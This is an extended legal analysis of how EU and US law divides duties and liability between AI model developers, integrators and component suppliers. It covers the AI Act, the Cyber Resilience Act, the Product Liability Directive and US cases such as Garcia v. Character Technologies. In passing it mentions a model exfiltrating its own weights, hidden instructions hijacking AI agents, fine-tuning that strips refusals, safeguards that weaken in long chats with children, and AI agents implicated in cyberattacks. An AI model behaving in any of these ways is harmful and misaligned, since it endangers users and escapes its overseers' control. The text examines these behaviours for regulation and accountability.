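The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain when a provider that gives its model away is exempt from some of these duties. A provider that qualifies doesn't have to prepare either set of documentation or, if it is based outside the EU, appoint a representative there. It must still have a copyright policy and publish the summary of its training data.

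To qualify, the provider must let anyone obtain, use, change and share the model for free. It must also publish the model's weights and architecture, along with information on its use, capabilities and limitations. Integrators therefore get some of the information that the missing documentation would have contained.

Under the guidelines, a model is disqualified if its licence bans commercial use or limits the number of users. Meta's licence for Llama 3.1 would fail because it requires the largest companies to get separate permission. A licence may still forbid particular dangerous uses if the restriction is proportionate and based on objective criteria. The European Commission (2025) also counts some indirect charges as payment, for example when the model is available only on the provider's own website and that site shows paid advertising.

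Models with systemic risk must follow the full rules, however open they are. Meta reported using about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train the largest version of Llama 3.1, so those rules would apply to that version even if it had a different licence.

### When an integrator takes over a provider's duties

The Act's most demanding rules apply to "high-risk" systems, which include those for purposes such as hiring, credit and education, and AI that serves as a safety component in certain regulated products. The system provider has to manage risks, prepare technical documentation, design the system to keep logs, and show that the system meets the requirements.

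The European Commission's *Article 25* page lists three ways another firm can become the provider of a high-risk system. It can put its own name on the system, although a contract may allocate the duties differently. It can make a substantial modification to a system that remains high-risk. Or it can change the purpose of an ordinary system in a way that makes it high-risk, as an employer would if it used a general chatbot to rank job applicants.

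The original provider then stops being responsible for that system but must help the new provider. The European Union's amending *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) specified that this help includes adequate technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. It also made providers who fail to help liable to fines, which under the Act can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

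The original provider can avoid this duty to help by clearly specifying that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. One sentence in the terms of use could be enough. An employer that ignored it would have all the duties of a provider but no right to the documents it needed to carry them out. That risk may deter careful employers, but careless ones probably won't read the terms.

If high-risk AI is part of a regulated product and carries the manufacturer's name, the manufacturer is the AI's provider. It can be hard to tell whether a product falls under this rule. AI in a toy is high-risk only if the toy needs an outside assessment and the AI either counts as a safety component or is itself the regulated product. The 2026 package excludes AI used only for convenience or assistance, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. FoloToy could argue that the chatbot in its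 Kumma bear was there for entertainment. A regulator could reply that the chatbot endangers health if it teaches a child to light matches.

These rules largely don't apply to cars. The EU regulates cars through vehicle law, which will incorporate similar requirements, so Article 25 doesn't determine who is responsible for Apollo or Autoware in an approved car.

An integrator can also become the provider of the model itself. If a developer outside Europe clearly excludes the EU from its model's market, a firm that builds the model into a product and sells the product there anyway takes on the model provider's duties, including documenting a model it didn't train.

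### Written agreements with suppliers

Even if no duties transfer to another party, Article 25 requires the provider of a high-risk system to make a written agreement with each supplier. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply with the Act. The 2026 package explicitly added AI models to the list of supplies. Suppliers of free, open-source tools are exempt, but suppliers of general-purpose models are not, as the European Commission's *Recital 89* confirms.

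Read literally, this requires the developer of a free model to sign an agreement with every firm that downloads it for use in a high-risk product, including firms the developer does not know. A licence is a kind of written agreement, but the MIT and Apache licences do not oblige the developer to provide any help.

Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, found the same difficulty with hosted models. A firm may build a high-risk product on Microsoft's Copilot, which uses OpenAI's models, without having any contract with OpenAI. An AI agent that gives financial advice may consult a search engine while it works, and the search company won't know that it has become a supplier. Schnurr proposes that information should follow existing contracts, so OpenAI would inform Microsoft, and Microsoft would inform the firm building the product. Suppliers would have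 to help only firms with which they have a contract about the high-risk system. They could exclude high-risk uses in their terms, unless they knew about a use and had accepted it.

This is more practical than expecting an integrator to track down every supplier. But a warning would get through only if each firm passed it on, and Schnurr acknowledges that Article 25 largely leaves undefined what suppliers owe one another. CERRE, a Brussels think tank, published the paper in a series supported by members including Apple and Microsoft, which would benefit from narrower duties. The proposal could still be sound, but small integrators with little power to negotiate would lose the most from it.

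### The one-third test

Many integrators fine-tune a model before using it, and the Act doesn't specify when this makes them the provider of a new model. Under the Commission's guidelines, it does when the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indicative threshold, a firm becomes a model provider if its modification takes more than one third of the computation used to train the original.

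The usual estimate of training computation is C ≈ 6ND, where N is the number of parameters (the model's weights) and D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data. A firm that retrains all the parameters on d tokens uses about 6Nd. It passes the threshold when

6Nd > ⅓ × 6ND, or d > D/3.

The size of the model cancels out, so the firm needs at least a third as much data as the original developer used.

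Meta trained Llama 3.1 8B, which has 8 billion parameters, on about 15 trillion tokens, using roughly 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP. The threshold is a third of that, 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP, or 5 trillion tokens. Suppose a firm fine-tunes the model on 50,000 customer-service conversations averaging 200 tokens each, with three passes through the data. This takes 30 million tokens and about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. The firm would have to do roughly 170,000 times as much training to become a model provider.

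If a firm doesn't know how much computation the original model took and can't estimate it, the guidelines set a fallback threshold. This is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP if the original model has systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ FLOP otherwise. The Commission generally considers a model to be general-purpose above 10²³ FLOP.

Oddly, a firm's duties can depend on whether the original developer disclosed how much compute it used to train the model. Suppose a model with systemic risk took 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train and a firm modifies it using 5 × 10²⁴, or a tenth as much. If the firm knows the original figure, its threshold is about 1.7 × 10²⁵ and it isn't a model provider. If the developer has kept the figure secret, the threshold falls to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ and the firm becomes a provider. It would then have to notify the Commission and carry out the systemic-risk duties.

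For models without systemic risk, crossing the threshold has milder consequences. The firm has to document only its modification, including the data it used, not the whole model. If the firm fine-tunes a hosted model through the developer's API, the Commission may not consider it the modifier, since the developer still controls the weights.

### Does computing power track risk?

The Commission expects a modification of this size to change a model significantly, which seems reasonable, but smaller modifications aren't necessarily safe. In Cao and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on harmless general instructions badly weakened its refusals, while training it on medical questions did not. The content of the data mattered far more than any amount of computation near the threshold.

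Firms can also make a model more dangerous with little or no training, for example by teaching it to use tools or changing its system prompt. Conversely, a firm could use a third of the original training computation to teach a model several more languages without adding much risk.

CERRE (2025) questioned whether training computation is a sufficient measure of a model's risk, "or even necessary". That criticism concerns the Act's thresholds for original models, but it applies even more strongly to modifications. Much larger models are usually more capable, but the length of a fine-tuning run does not similarly predict how many refusals it removes.

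The test has practical advantages. A firm can calculate the figure before it starts training, and a regulator can check it without testing the model. The test also avoids imposing a provider's duties on the many small developers who share modified models on sites such as Hugging Face. The Commission admits that few modifications currently meet the test and says it may change its approach as the technology develops. The guidelines aren't binding, and the Court of Justice could decide that a much smaller modification had changed a model's risk enough to make the modifier a provider.

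The current test identifies firms that have done a lot of training, so it is a sensible way to decide who should document training data. But it is poorly suited to finding firms that have weakened a safeguard, which would require a regulator to compare how the original and modified models answer the same harmful requests.

A fine-tuner below the threshold still has duties as the provider of its finished system. Since 2 December 2026, for example, the Act has banned AI systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers systems designed for this purpose. It also covers systems that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such images without significant technical changes, if their provider hasn't taken reasonable measures to prevent it. A firm that removed an image model's filters with an hour of training could violate the ban. A deployer violates it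 only by using a system in order to make such images.

### Dates now in force

The high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026. The amending package postponed them, mainly because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies had by then published only one of the standards for high-risk AI, the one on quality management. The Commission hadn't yet requested any for general-purpose models.

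| Date | What starts |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of model providers under the AI Act |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's power to enforce those duties |
| 11 September 2026 | Reporting of exploited flaws and severe incidents under the Cyber Resilience Act |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on AI systems for non-consensual sexual images and child sexual abuse material |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for models already on the market before August 2025 |
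| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules, including Article 25, for uses such as hiring and credit |
| 11 December 2027 | Most other duties under the Cyber Resilience Act |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules, including Article 25, for AI in regulated products |

Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information from model providers, test their models, order them to reduce risks or withdraw a model, and fine them up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) said this made Brussels the world's top AI regulator. *Brussels Just Started Asking for Proof* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the European AI Board, which brings together the member states, had enforcement priorities and recent AI incidents on its agenda when it met on 17 September.

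Integrators can complain to the AI Office about a model provider, which gives small firms some leverage they lack in negotiations. An order to withdraw a model would work well only if the model is hosted.

Different regulators also supervise different parts of the supply chain. The AI Office supervises the models, along with most systems that a company builds on a model from its own corporate group. National authorities supervise most of the rest. If Kumma were on sale in Europe, the AI Office would supervise OpenAI's model and a national authority would supervise FoloToy's bear, but neither would automatically see the whole product.

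### Security flaws in components

The Cyber Resilience Act covers most hardware and software sold in the EU, from phones to smart toys. It puts most duties on the product's manufacturer, who must check that parts from other firms don't make the product insecure. The Act's introductory text suggests checking whether a component receives regular security updates and whether public databases list known flaws in it. Manufacturers must also check free software components, even if the developers earn nothing from them and have no duties under the Act.

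From December 2027, a manufacturer that finds a flaw in a component must report it to whoever makes or maintains the component. It must also fix the flaw in its own product and, if it has written a correction, share the code with the maintainer. Information usually passes from supplier to integrator, and this duty reverses that. If an open-source project has many users, one company's discovery could protect all the others.

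Since 11 September 2026, a manufacturer that learns an attacker is exploiting a flaw in its product has had to send an early warning within 24 hours to the national cybersecurity response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. A fuller notification is due within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. The manufacturer must also inform affected users. A similar timetable applies to severe security incidents. These duties also cover products sold before the Act, so a phone maker has to report attacks on old models that it no longer updates.

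The Act has lighter rules for "open-source software stewards", organisations such as foundations that support free software intended for commercial use. The foundation that now looks after the Model Context Protocol would probably qualify. A steward must have a cybersecurity policy, cooperate with the authorities, and report exploited flaws to the extent that it takes part in development, but it can't be fined. This seems fair, because a steward often has little money and no control over the products that use its software. But if the steward doesn't fix a flaw, every manufacturer that uses the code has to find its own solution.

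The Cyber Resilience Act fits AI models less well. It counts remote computing as part of a product only if the manufacturer designed it or is responsible for its design, so OpenAI's model probably didn't count as part of Kumma. It is also unclear whether a file of weights on its own counts as software. The Act deals with weaknesses that attackers can exploit. A hidden instruction that takes over an AI agent would probably qualify, but dangerous advice to a child who asked an innocent question would not. High-risk AI systems that meet the Act's cybersecurity requirements generally satisfy those of the AI Act as well.

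### American developers and deployers

American state laws on AI mostly follow one of two approaches. California and New York regulate the developers of the most powerful models, whatever customers use them for. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Large developers must publish a safety framework, and all covered developers must publish a report when they release a new model. Covered developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert an authority if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident.

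Neither law requires much of the firms that build on these models. Neither requires the developer to send those firms incident reports, though they can read the published documents.

Other laws regulate particular uses. Colorado's 2024 AI Act had the clearest division between developers and deployers. It would have required developers of systems for decisions such as hiring and lending to give deployers documentation, and to tell the state attorney general and all known deployers within 90 days of discovering discrimination. Deployers would have had to assess the system's effects, inform the people concerned and report discrimination themselves. The state postponed the law and then, in May 2026, replaced it with a narrower one that takes effect on 1 January 2027. The new law still requires developers to document their systems for deployers, but it concentrates on notices and explanations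 for the people affected.

California's law on companion chatbots applies to the operator, the firm that makes the chatbot available to users. The operator must have a procedure for conversations about suicide and add protections for users it knows are children. The company that supplied the underlying model has no duties under this law unless it is also the operator. This is sensible in that the operator knows its users, but the operator may depend on the model developer for any protection inside the model.

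Congress had not passed any of its main proposals on frontier AI by early December 2026, so AI-specific duties still depend mainly on state law. A federal law focused on developers, like California's and New York's, would be well suited to dangers that come from a model's own abilities, but would do less about a firm that puts an unsuitable model in a toy or turns off a filter.

### Who must report a fault, and who holds the logs

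| Law | Who must tell whom | Who keeps the logs |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act: model with systemic risk | The model provider tells the AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | No specific rule on sharing logs with integrators |
| AI Act: high-risk system | The deployer tells the system provider and the authorities; the system provider tells the authorities | The system provider and deployer each keep the logs they control, for at least six months |
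| Cyber Resilience Act | The manufacturer tells the authorities and users and, from December 2027, the component's maintainer | Products must be able to record security-related activity |
| California's frontier law | The developer tells the state | No specific rule |

For models with systemic risk, the AI Office defines a serious incident broadly enough to include a major cyberattack on the provider and the theft of the model's weights, even by the model itself. But providers report these incidents to regulators rather than integrators. Providers must also keep their documentation for integrators up to date, and those updates may eventually reveal a fault, but much less directly than a warning would.

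Suppose that in 2028 an employer notices that its recruitment software has rejected almost everyone over 50 for two months. This would probably be a serious incident under the AI Act, because the Act's definition includes breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The employer must immediately tell the firm that supplied the software. That firm normally has up to 15 days to report the incident to the national authority, and must then investigate it.

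The firm's own logs show which applications it sent to the model and what scores came back, but they may not show whether the model's supplier had changed a filter or sent some requests to a different model. That information is in the supplier's logs. Schnurr notes that integrators typically can't see the logs kept by the supplier of a hosted model, and that the Act requires integrators to keep only the logs under their own control. The Act's article on incident reporting doesn't oblige suppliers to help with an investigation, so the firm is entitled only to the help its written agreement promises.

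Even a cooperative supplier may no longer have the records. Anthropic keeps prompts and answers from Fable 5 for up to 30 days, so at least half of the two months would be missing. The recruitment firm could reduce the problem by recording the exact model name, system prompt and full answer for every request. If it ran an open-weight model on its own computers, it could keep all the logs itself, but it would have to find the fault without the developer's help.

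None of these laws clearly requires a model provider to warn all integrators when one of them finds a dangerous fault. American vehicle law comes closer, since a part maker that reports a safety defect must name every manufacturer that bought the part. The provider of a hosted model could likewise name its direct customers, because it already has a list of them for billing.

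## Who compensates an injured person

Fines under the AI Act go to public funds, so a person hurt by an AI product has to claim compensation separately, usually from a company. A firm may have to pay even if it followed every safety rule. If nobody was hurt, a firm may owe no compensation even if it broke several rules.

In an ordinary accident claim, the injured person must prove that somebody was at fault, for example that a company skipped a test that a careful company would have run. Under strict liability, a manufacturer must pay if a defect in its product caused the harm, even if the manufacturer was careful. Supporters argue that the manufacturer earns money from the product and can insure against accidents, while a customer can seldom find out what went wrong during development. But the claimant must still prove that the product was defective, and with software that may be as hard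 as proving carelessness.

The European Union has had strict liability for products since 1985. The *Directive on liability for defective products* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, replaces those rules for products that reach the EU market after 8 December 2026. The EU corrected this date from 9 December, according to *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), an alert from the international law firm Reed Smith. The old rules still govern earlier products, so a toy that reached the market in November 2026 stays under them even if it injures a child in 2028.

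### Software, advice and the harms that count

Lawyers long disagreed about whether software was a product under the 1985 rules. The new Directive counts it as one, whether it comes on a device, as a download or as an online service, and treats the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer. It doesn't count information or "mere source code" as a product.

The line between software and information could matter a lot for chatbots. In 2021 the Court of Justice considered an Austrian newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when the writer meant minutes. A reader suffered a toxic reaction. The court held that the bad advice didn't make the newspaper a defective product. If a chatbot gave the same advice, its developer could cite this ruling. But the new Directive's introductory text says that manufacturers should design software and algorithms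 to prevent hazardous behaviour, and that a manufacturer remains liable if its product develops unexpected behaviour that causes harm. A court would probably treat a chatbot's answer as the behaviour of a product, though this is unsettled.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The court considers how people will foreseeably use the product, including how children are likely to behave, and the needs of its intended users. A warning doesn't cure a defect, so the maker of a toy bear that teaches children to light matches couldn't avoid liability by printing "adult supervision required" on the box.

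Under the Directive, people, but not companies, can claim compensation for death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm. They can also claim for the loss of personal data, such as family photographs, and for damage to property other than the defective product itself and things used only for work. National law determines whether they also receive money for pain and suffering.

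The Directive leaves out some of the harms that AI is most likely to cause. Discrimination, invasion of privacy and purely financial loss aren't grounds for a claim on their own. Job applicants over 50 rejected by faulty recruitment software would have to use discrimination law instead. If a thief exploited an unpatched phone to empty someone's bank account, the victim probably couldn't recover the money under the Directive, but might recover the cost of restoring files the thief destroyed.

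### Proving that software was defective

The claimant must prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them. Because the company being sued usually holds the evidence, a court can order it to disclose that evidence once the claimant has presented a plausible case. The court can also require the company to present technical material in a form people can understand.

A court must presume that the product was defective if the company fails to disclose this evidence, if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. A product that lacks a legally required logging function meets the second condition. This gives firms building high-risk AI systems a financial reason to include the logging that the AI Act will require.

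Another presumption helps claimants who face "excessive difficulties" because of technical complexity. They only have to show that a defect was likely, or that the defect was a likely cause of the harm. They don't have to explain how the AI system works or why that makes the case hard to prove. The company can still rebut any of these presumptions with evidence.

A family suing over an AI toy's answer would start with the record of the conversation, if anyone kept one. The court could then order the toymaker to disclose its system prompt and tests. If the model's developer is also a defendant, the court could order the developer to disclose any safety evaluations that the toymaker never saw.

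### When the injured person can sue the component maker

American recall law makes the vehicle manufacturer responsible for original parts in its vehicles. The Product Liability Directive similarly makes the manufacturer of the finished product liable for defective components that it built in or agreed to connect. But under Article 8, the component's manufacturer is also liable if the component made the product defective.

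A component can be intangible, such as an online service that the product needs to perform one of its functions. One example in the Directive is a voice assistant that controls other products. A hosted model that generates a talking bear's replies would probably count too, because the toymaker chose to connect it. The Cyber Resilience Act, by contrast, probably wouldn't treat the model as part of the bear.

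A manufacturer doesn't agree to a connection merely by making it technically possible or failing to prohibit it. If openpilot steered a car into a wall, the carmaker would have a good argument that it never agreed to the installation. The injured person could still sue comma.ai if openpilot was defective, because the Directive allows a claim against the maker of an added component that is itself a product.

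Under Article 11(1)(f), a component maker isn't liable if it proves that the defect came from the design of the finished product or from instructions that the product's manufacturer gave it. The supplier of the pedestrian detector could use this defence against a claim over the van that drove faster than the supplier's manual assumed.

An AI developer may find the defence harder to prove. With a bear like Kumma, OpenAI could argue that instructions for lighting a match are harmless to most users, and that the toymaker created the danger by giving a general-purpose model to small children. The family could reply that a model whose safeguards weaken during long conversations, as PIRG's researchers observed with the bear, is defective in any product. A precise list of assumptions of use would help the developer. If it had told toymakers that its tests covered only adults and conversations of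 up to ten minutes, it could show that the toymaker ignored those limits.

Under Article 15, a company can't use a contract to exclude or limit its liability to an injured person. A usage policy that bans use in toys for small children might be evidence of who designed the dangerous feature, but the developer can't use it to refuse a valid claim.

If both firms are liable, Article 12 makes them jointly liable, so the injured person can collect the full amount from either one. The firm that pays can then try to recover some of it from the other. Joint liability matters most when one firm is small or insolvent. The injured person receives the same amount even if a third party helped cause the harm, such as a hacker who exploited a flaw in the product. The injured person's own negligence can reduce the amount, for example if they failed to install an update that would have prevented the harm.

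Kumma's maker is in Singapore and OpenAI is in the United States, which could make it hard for a European family to collect. The Directive also makes the importer liable, along with any EU representative the manufacturer has appointed for specified legal tasks. The AI Act requires most foreign model providers, other than exempt open-source ones, to appoint a representative in the EU, and a family might be able to sue that representative. If no manufacturer, importer or other responsible firm in the EU can be found, the shop that sold the product becomes liable unless it names one, or its own supplier, within a month of the injured person's request.

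### Free software and the firms that build on it

Article 2(2) exempts free and open-source software that someone develops or supplies outside a commercial activity. A volunteer who contributes code to such a project isn't liable for an accident involving a product that uses it. A manufacturer that builds the software into a commercial product is liable for the software's defects. The injured person can therefore claim only against that manufacturer and other firms that sell the product.

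The Autoware Foundation would normally qualify because it is a non-profit that gives its software away. A bus maker that uses Autoware would then be solely liable for a perception error that thousands of outside contributors might have introduced or missed. The bus maker therefore has a strong reason to test the software thoroughly, and perhaps to buy a version from a company that is also liable for it.

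The Directive covers products, including software, that a business supplies free of charge in the course of its trade. It also treats software as commercial if users provide personal data in exchange for it, unless the developer uses the data only to improve the software's security or compatibility. Baidu gives Apollo away, but in 2017 it was building a driving business around the software. It might still argue that it published only source code, which the Directive doesn't count as a product. If a court rejected that argument, Baidu's disclaimer of liability would not protect it from an injured person's claim.

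The position of open-weight models is less clear. The Directive describes free and open-source software as code that anyone can use, change and share, but doesn't mention weights. A court might exempt a university's Apache-licensed model without much difficulty, but Meta's Llama 3.1 licence restricts uses and users, and Meta is a business. DeepSeek and Alibaba use much freer licences, but they also sell access to their models. Courts will probably have to decide whether the two companies release weights as part of that business.

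### Control after release

A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by proving that the defect probably arose after it put the product on the market, for example when a customer has damaged a ladder. But software can change every week, so the Directive limits this defence for manufacturers that keep control of their products.

Under Article 4(5), control includes the ability to supply updates, directly or through another firm. Article 11(2) removes the defence if the defect came from a connected service, the software or an update to it, a substantial modification, or the lack of an update needed for safety, provided the cause was within the manufacturer's control. So a carmaker whose update introduces a braking fault can't argue that the car was safe when it left the factory.

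The court judges a product by the safety that people could expect when it left the manufacturer's control, which may be years after the sale. The manufacturer can defend itself by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the best scientific knowledge available. But if it still controlled the product after the sale, it can't rely only on what experts knew when the product was sold.

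For phones, this places liability on the companies that release the updates. A phone maker that received a fix from Google but never released it would find it hard to avoid liability if an attacker used the flaw to destroy a customer's data. Google might be liable for a fault in a component it updates directly, such as Play services. The Directive doesn't itself require anyone to provide updates, and the manufacturer isn't responsible if the owner refuses to install them.

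A manufacturer may still control a product after the published support period ends, because Article 4(5) depends on the ability to supply updates, not a promise to do so. Samsung could presumably still send a patch to a phone it removed from its support list last year. However, a court must consider the product's expected lifespan, and few buyers expect security patches for an eight-year-old phone. A claim generally expires ten years after the product reaches the market. A substantial modification starts a new ten-year period, even if the manufacturer makes it through a software update.

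### The incentive to give up control

One objection to these rules is that they might encourage firms to give up the ability to fix their products after release, since keeping it increases their liability. An AI developer, for example, could publish a model's weights instead of hosting the model, and could not then correct the copies that other firms run.

Giving up control of a model gives its developer only a limited advantage, because it doesn't excuse a defect that already existed. If a model gives dangerous advice on the day of its release, it was already defective, and the developer can't blame a later event, whether it published the weights or kept them. Control matters mainly when the danger appears or becomes known after release.

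Suppose two companies release equally capable models in January 2027. One hosts its model and the other publishes the weights commercially. In March 2028 researchers discover a new way in which both models' safeguards fail, and in June a child is hurt because of it. The first company still controlled its model and had three months to add a filter, so it can't claim that the flaw was undiscoverable. The second company could argue that its control ended in January 2027, when nobody could have found the problem.

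That argument might fail because the second company can publish corrected weights on the same page, and Article 4(5) requires only the ability to "supply" updates. A court could decide that the company should have supplied a correction, and that it escapes liability only if it did so and integrators chose not to install it. But if the court decides that a developer has no control over downloaded copies, the law does favour the company that released its weights for download.

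Several things limit the incentive. A company that publishes its weights gives up some of the money it could earn from hosting the model. Its integrators remain liable to injured people, and may prefer a supplier that can fix faults and share the cost of compensation. Makers of connected products won't be able to simply stop providing updates once the Cyber Resilience Act's support duties start, though those duties fit AI models less well.

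The exemption for non-commercial software creates a larger difference than the rules on control, because it removes the developer's liability altogether. A company that wants to earn money from its model probably won't seek the exemption. It could matter more if a company paid a separate non-profit to release a model that supported the company's business, though a court might well treat the release as commercial.

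### One burn and three ways of supplying the model

Suppose a European toymaker sells a talking bear in 2027. After a long conversation, the bear explains to a six-year-old how to strike a match, and the child burns a hand and sets fire to a bedroom carpet. The treatment costs €15,000 and the repairs cost €5,000. The family can claim the full €20,000, plus any compensation national law allows for pain, but not the price of the bear.

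The toymaker is liable in every version of the case if the bear was defective. The model's developer is in a different position depending on how it supplied the model:

| How the toymaker obtained the model | Is the developer liable for a defect in the model? | The developer's most useful argument | If the toymaker is bankrupt |
|---|---|---|---|
| It calls a hosted model | Yes | The toymaker's design caused the danger | The family can collect €20,000 from the developer |
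| It downloaded weights that a company released commercially | Yes, if the court treats the weights as a product | The toymaker altered the model, or nobody could have found the flaw before release | The family can collect €20,000 from the developer if the argument fails |
| It downloaded weights that a university released non-commercially | No, if the exemption covers weights | The exemption | The family may receive nothing |

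Suppose the developer of the hosted model had learned two months earlier that long conversations weakened the model's safeguards. It could have changed the model or added a filter for every customer, and its failure to do so would count against it. If the toymaker had written a system prompt telling the bear to answer every question in full, the developer would have a much stronger defense under Article 11(1)(f).

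If the toymaker used the company's weights, the outcome may depend on whether it fine-tuned them. An expert could put the same questions to the original model and the toymaker's version. If only the toymaker's version explains how to strike a match, the developer can argue that the defect arose after it released the weights. This comparison is easier with a downloaded model than with a hosted one, because the developer of a hosted model may have retired the version the child used. The result would need careful interpretation, because Cao and colleagues found that repeated training on the same data could produce quite different refusal rates.

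If the toy uses the university's weights, the family depends on the toymaker and its insurer for compensation. EU countries may set up compensation funds for people who can't collect from anyone liable, but the Directive doesn't require them to.

### How far national laws have changed

The directive binds companies only once it is put into national law, which each of the 27 EU countries must do by 9 December 2026. With fewer than four months left, Reed Smith found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve countries had prepared drafts, seven had taken only early steps, and five, including Spain and Portugal, had made no known public progress. LexBlog's *EU member states begin rolling out new product liability rules* (2025), in a count updated to August 2026, listed the same three countries as finished but only eight with published bills. Germany, Slovakia and the Netherlands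 were on course to adopt their laws in the autumn.

In a country that misses the deadline, an injured person can't rely on the Directive directly against a company. National judges must interpret existing law in line with the Directive as far as they can. The person may also be able to claim compensation from the state for its delay, but both options are weaker than a clear right to sue the model's developer.

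National versions of the Directive will also differ. AI developers might often use the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect, but Finland doesn't allow it. Finland and Sweden also proposed dropping the word "excessive" from the test of how difficult proof must be for the presumption to apply. Lanphear, Speier and Vandenberghe (2026), lawyers at Reed Smith who write for the companies' side, warn that this could encourage claimants to sue wherever the presumption is easiest to obtain. It isn't clear that the Directive allows the change, since countries generally can't be stricter or more lenient than its text.

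### The American component-parts doctrine

Product liability in the United States is mainly state law. Courts generally apply strict liability to a manufacturing fault, such as a cracked part. For a faulty design, courts in many states ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have been safer, which is close to asking whether the manufacturer was careless.

Many courts also follow the component-parts doctrine, which limits when a supplier is liable for somebody else's finished product. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of the law, a supplier can be liable if the component itself was defective and caused the harm. It can also be liable if it substantially participated in integrating the component into the product's design, the integration made the product defective, and that defect caused the harm.

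A supplier that sells a sound part and has no role in designing the buyer's product is not liable if the buyer uses the part badly. Otherwise every maker of valves or switches would have to inspect its customers' machines. Giving technical advice about the part or making it to the buyer's specifications doesn't by itself count as substantial participation in the design.

In both Europe and the United States, a component supplier may escape liability if the integrator's design caused the danger. In Europe the supplier must prove this as a defence, whereas in the United States the claimant generally has to prove that the component was defective or that the supplier took part in integrating it. The burden of proof could therefore decide a case in which nobody can say exactly why a model gave a dangerous answer.

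The doctrine is awkward to apply to foundation models because their developers expect customers to adapt them. Providing an API and a public guide seems closer to selling a switch than to helping design the customer's product. If the developer's engineers fine-tune the model for a children's app and help write its system prompt, they have probably taken part in the app's design. The doctrine therefore gives a cautious supplier some reason to avoid helping customers with safety, even when its help would make the product safer.

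### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in 2024 after forming an attachment to a chatbot on Character.AI, a service for conversations with fictional characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued both Google and Character Technologies, the company behind the service. She argued that Google had supplied a component of a defective product.

In May 2025 a federal court in Florida allowed most of Garcia's claims to proceed. Eric Goldman's blog post *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* lists the allegations the court relied on for the component claim. Garcia alleged that Google had invented and first built the underlying model, contributed technology to the app, and played a substantial part in integrating its models into it. Google also gave Character Technologies access to its cloud computers. Garcia alleged that the integration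 made the app defective and caused her son's death.

The court had to decide whether the app was a product. It allowed the product liability claims about the app's design, such as its lack of age checks, but not those about the ideas or expressions in its conversations. It also declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as speech protected by the First Amendment.

Goldman, an American law professor, called the decision extremely dangerous for the AI industry. He read it as suggesting that anyone who offers a language model for others to build into their products could be strictly liable for harm those products cause. Developers might then stop supplying models to other firms and sell only their own applications, which would leave the market even more concentrated. He also rejected the distinction between an app's design and its content, arguing that a court can't discuss the alleged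 flaws without discussing what the app communicates.

Goldman's first criticism seems to go further than the ruling. Garcia alleged an unusually close relationship, in which Google built the original model and then helped to integrate it. A developer that only sells access through an API could distinguish its case on those facts. But Goldman is right that the court gave little guidance on where participation begins, and many developers also provide cloud services and technical help. His second criticism is stronger, because a character that professes love to a teenager is much harder to classify than a missing age check, which is easily treated as design.

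The court was ruling on a motion to dismiss, so it assumed the alleged facts were true and asked whether they could support a claim. It didn't find that Google had supplied a component, that the app was defective, or that either company had caused the death. Google denied creating any part of the app. At a later stage, it could have presented evidence about its actual role and any safety changes made since its employees first raised concerns.

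No court reached that stage. In January 2026 Google, Character Technologies and Garcia told the court they had agreed to settle, along with families in several other states. They did not publish the terms. The settlement may have compensated the family, but it left the component question undecided, and the May 2025 ruling does not bind other courts.

### Other American claims against model developers

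Most of the best-known injury claims don't test the component-parts doctrine, because one company made both the model and the application. In August 2025, for example, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT. If their claim succeeds, it may help establish when a chatbot's answer counts as a product defect, but it won't decide who pays when one firm makes the model and another builds the chatbot.

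*Mobley v. Workday*, a hiring case, bears more directly on how responsibility is divided between supplier and customer. In 2024, a California federal court allowed a job applicant's claim to proceed on the theory that a supplier of AI screening software had acted as the employers' agent (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026, *Law at the Speed of AI*). The claim relies on discrimination law instead of product liability, so it could help people whose losses are financial. This was also a ruling on the pleadings.

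On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI over several alleged cyberattacks involving its AI agents, including one on Hugging Face in July. According to Blycha and colleagues, the state alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested very capable models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about their safety. The case could clarify what precautions a model developer is legally required to take. But because the state is the claimant, an injured person would still have to bring a separate claim and prove that the lack of safeguards caused the injury.

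### The European dispute over AI liability

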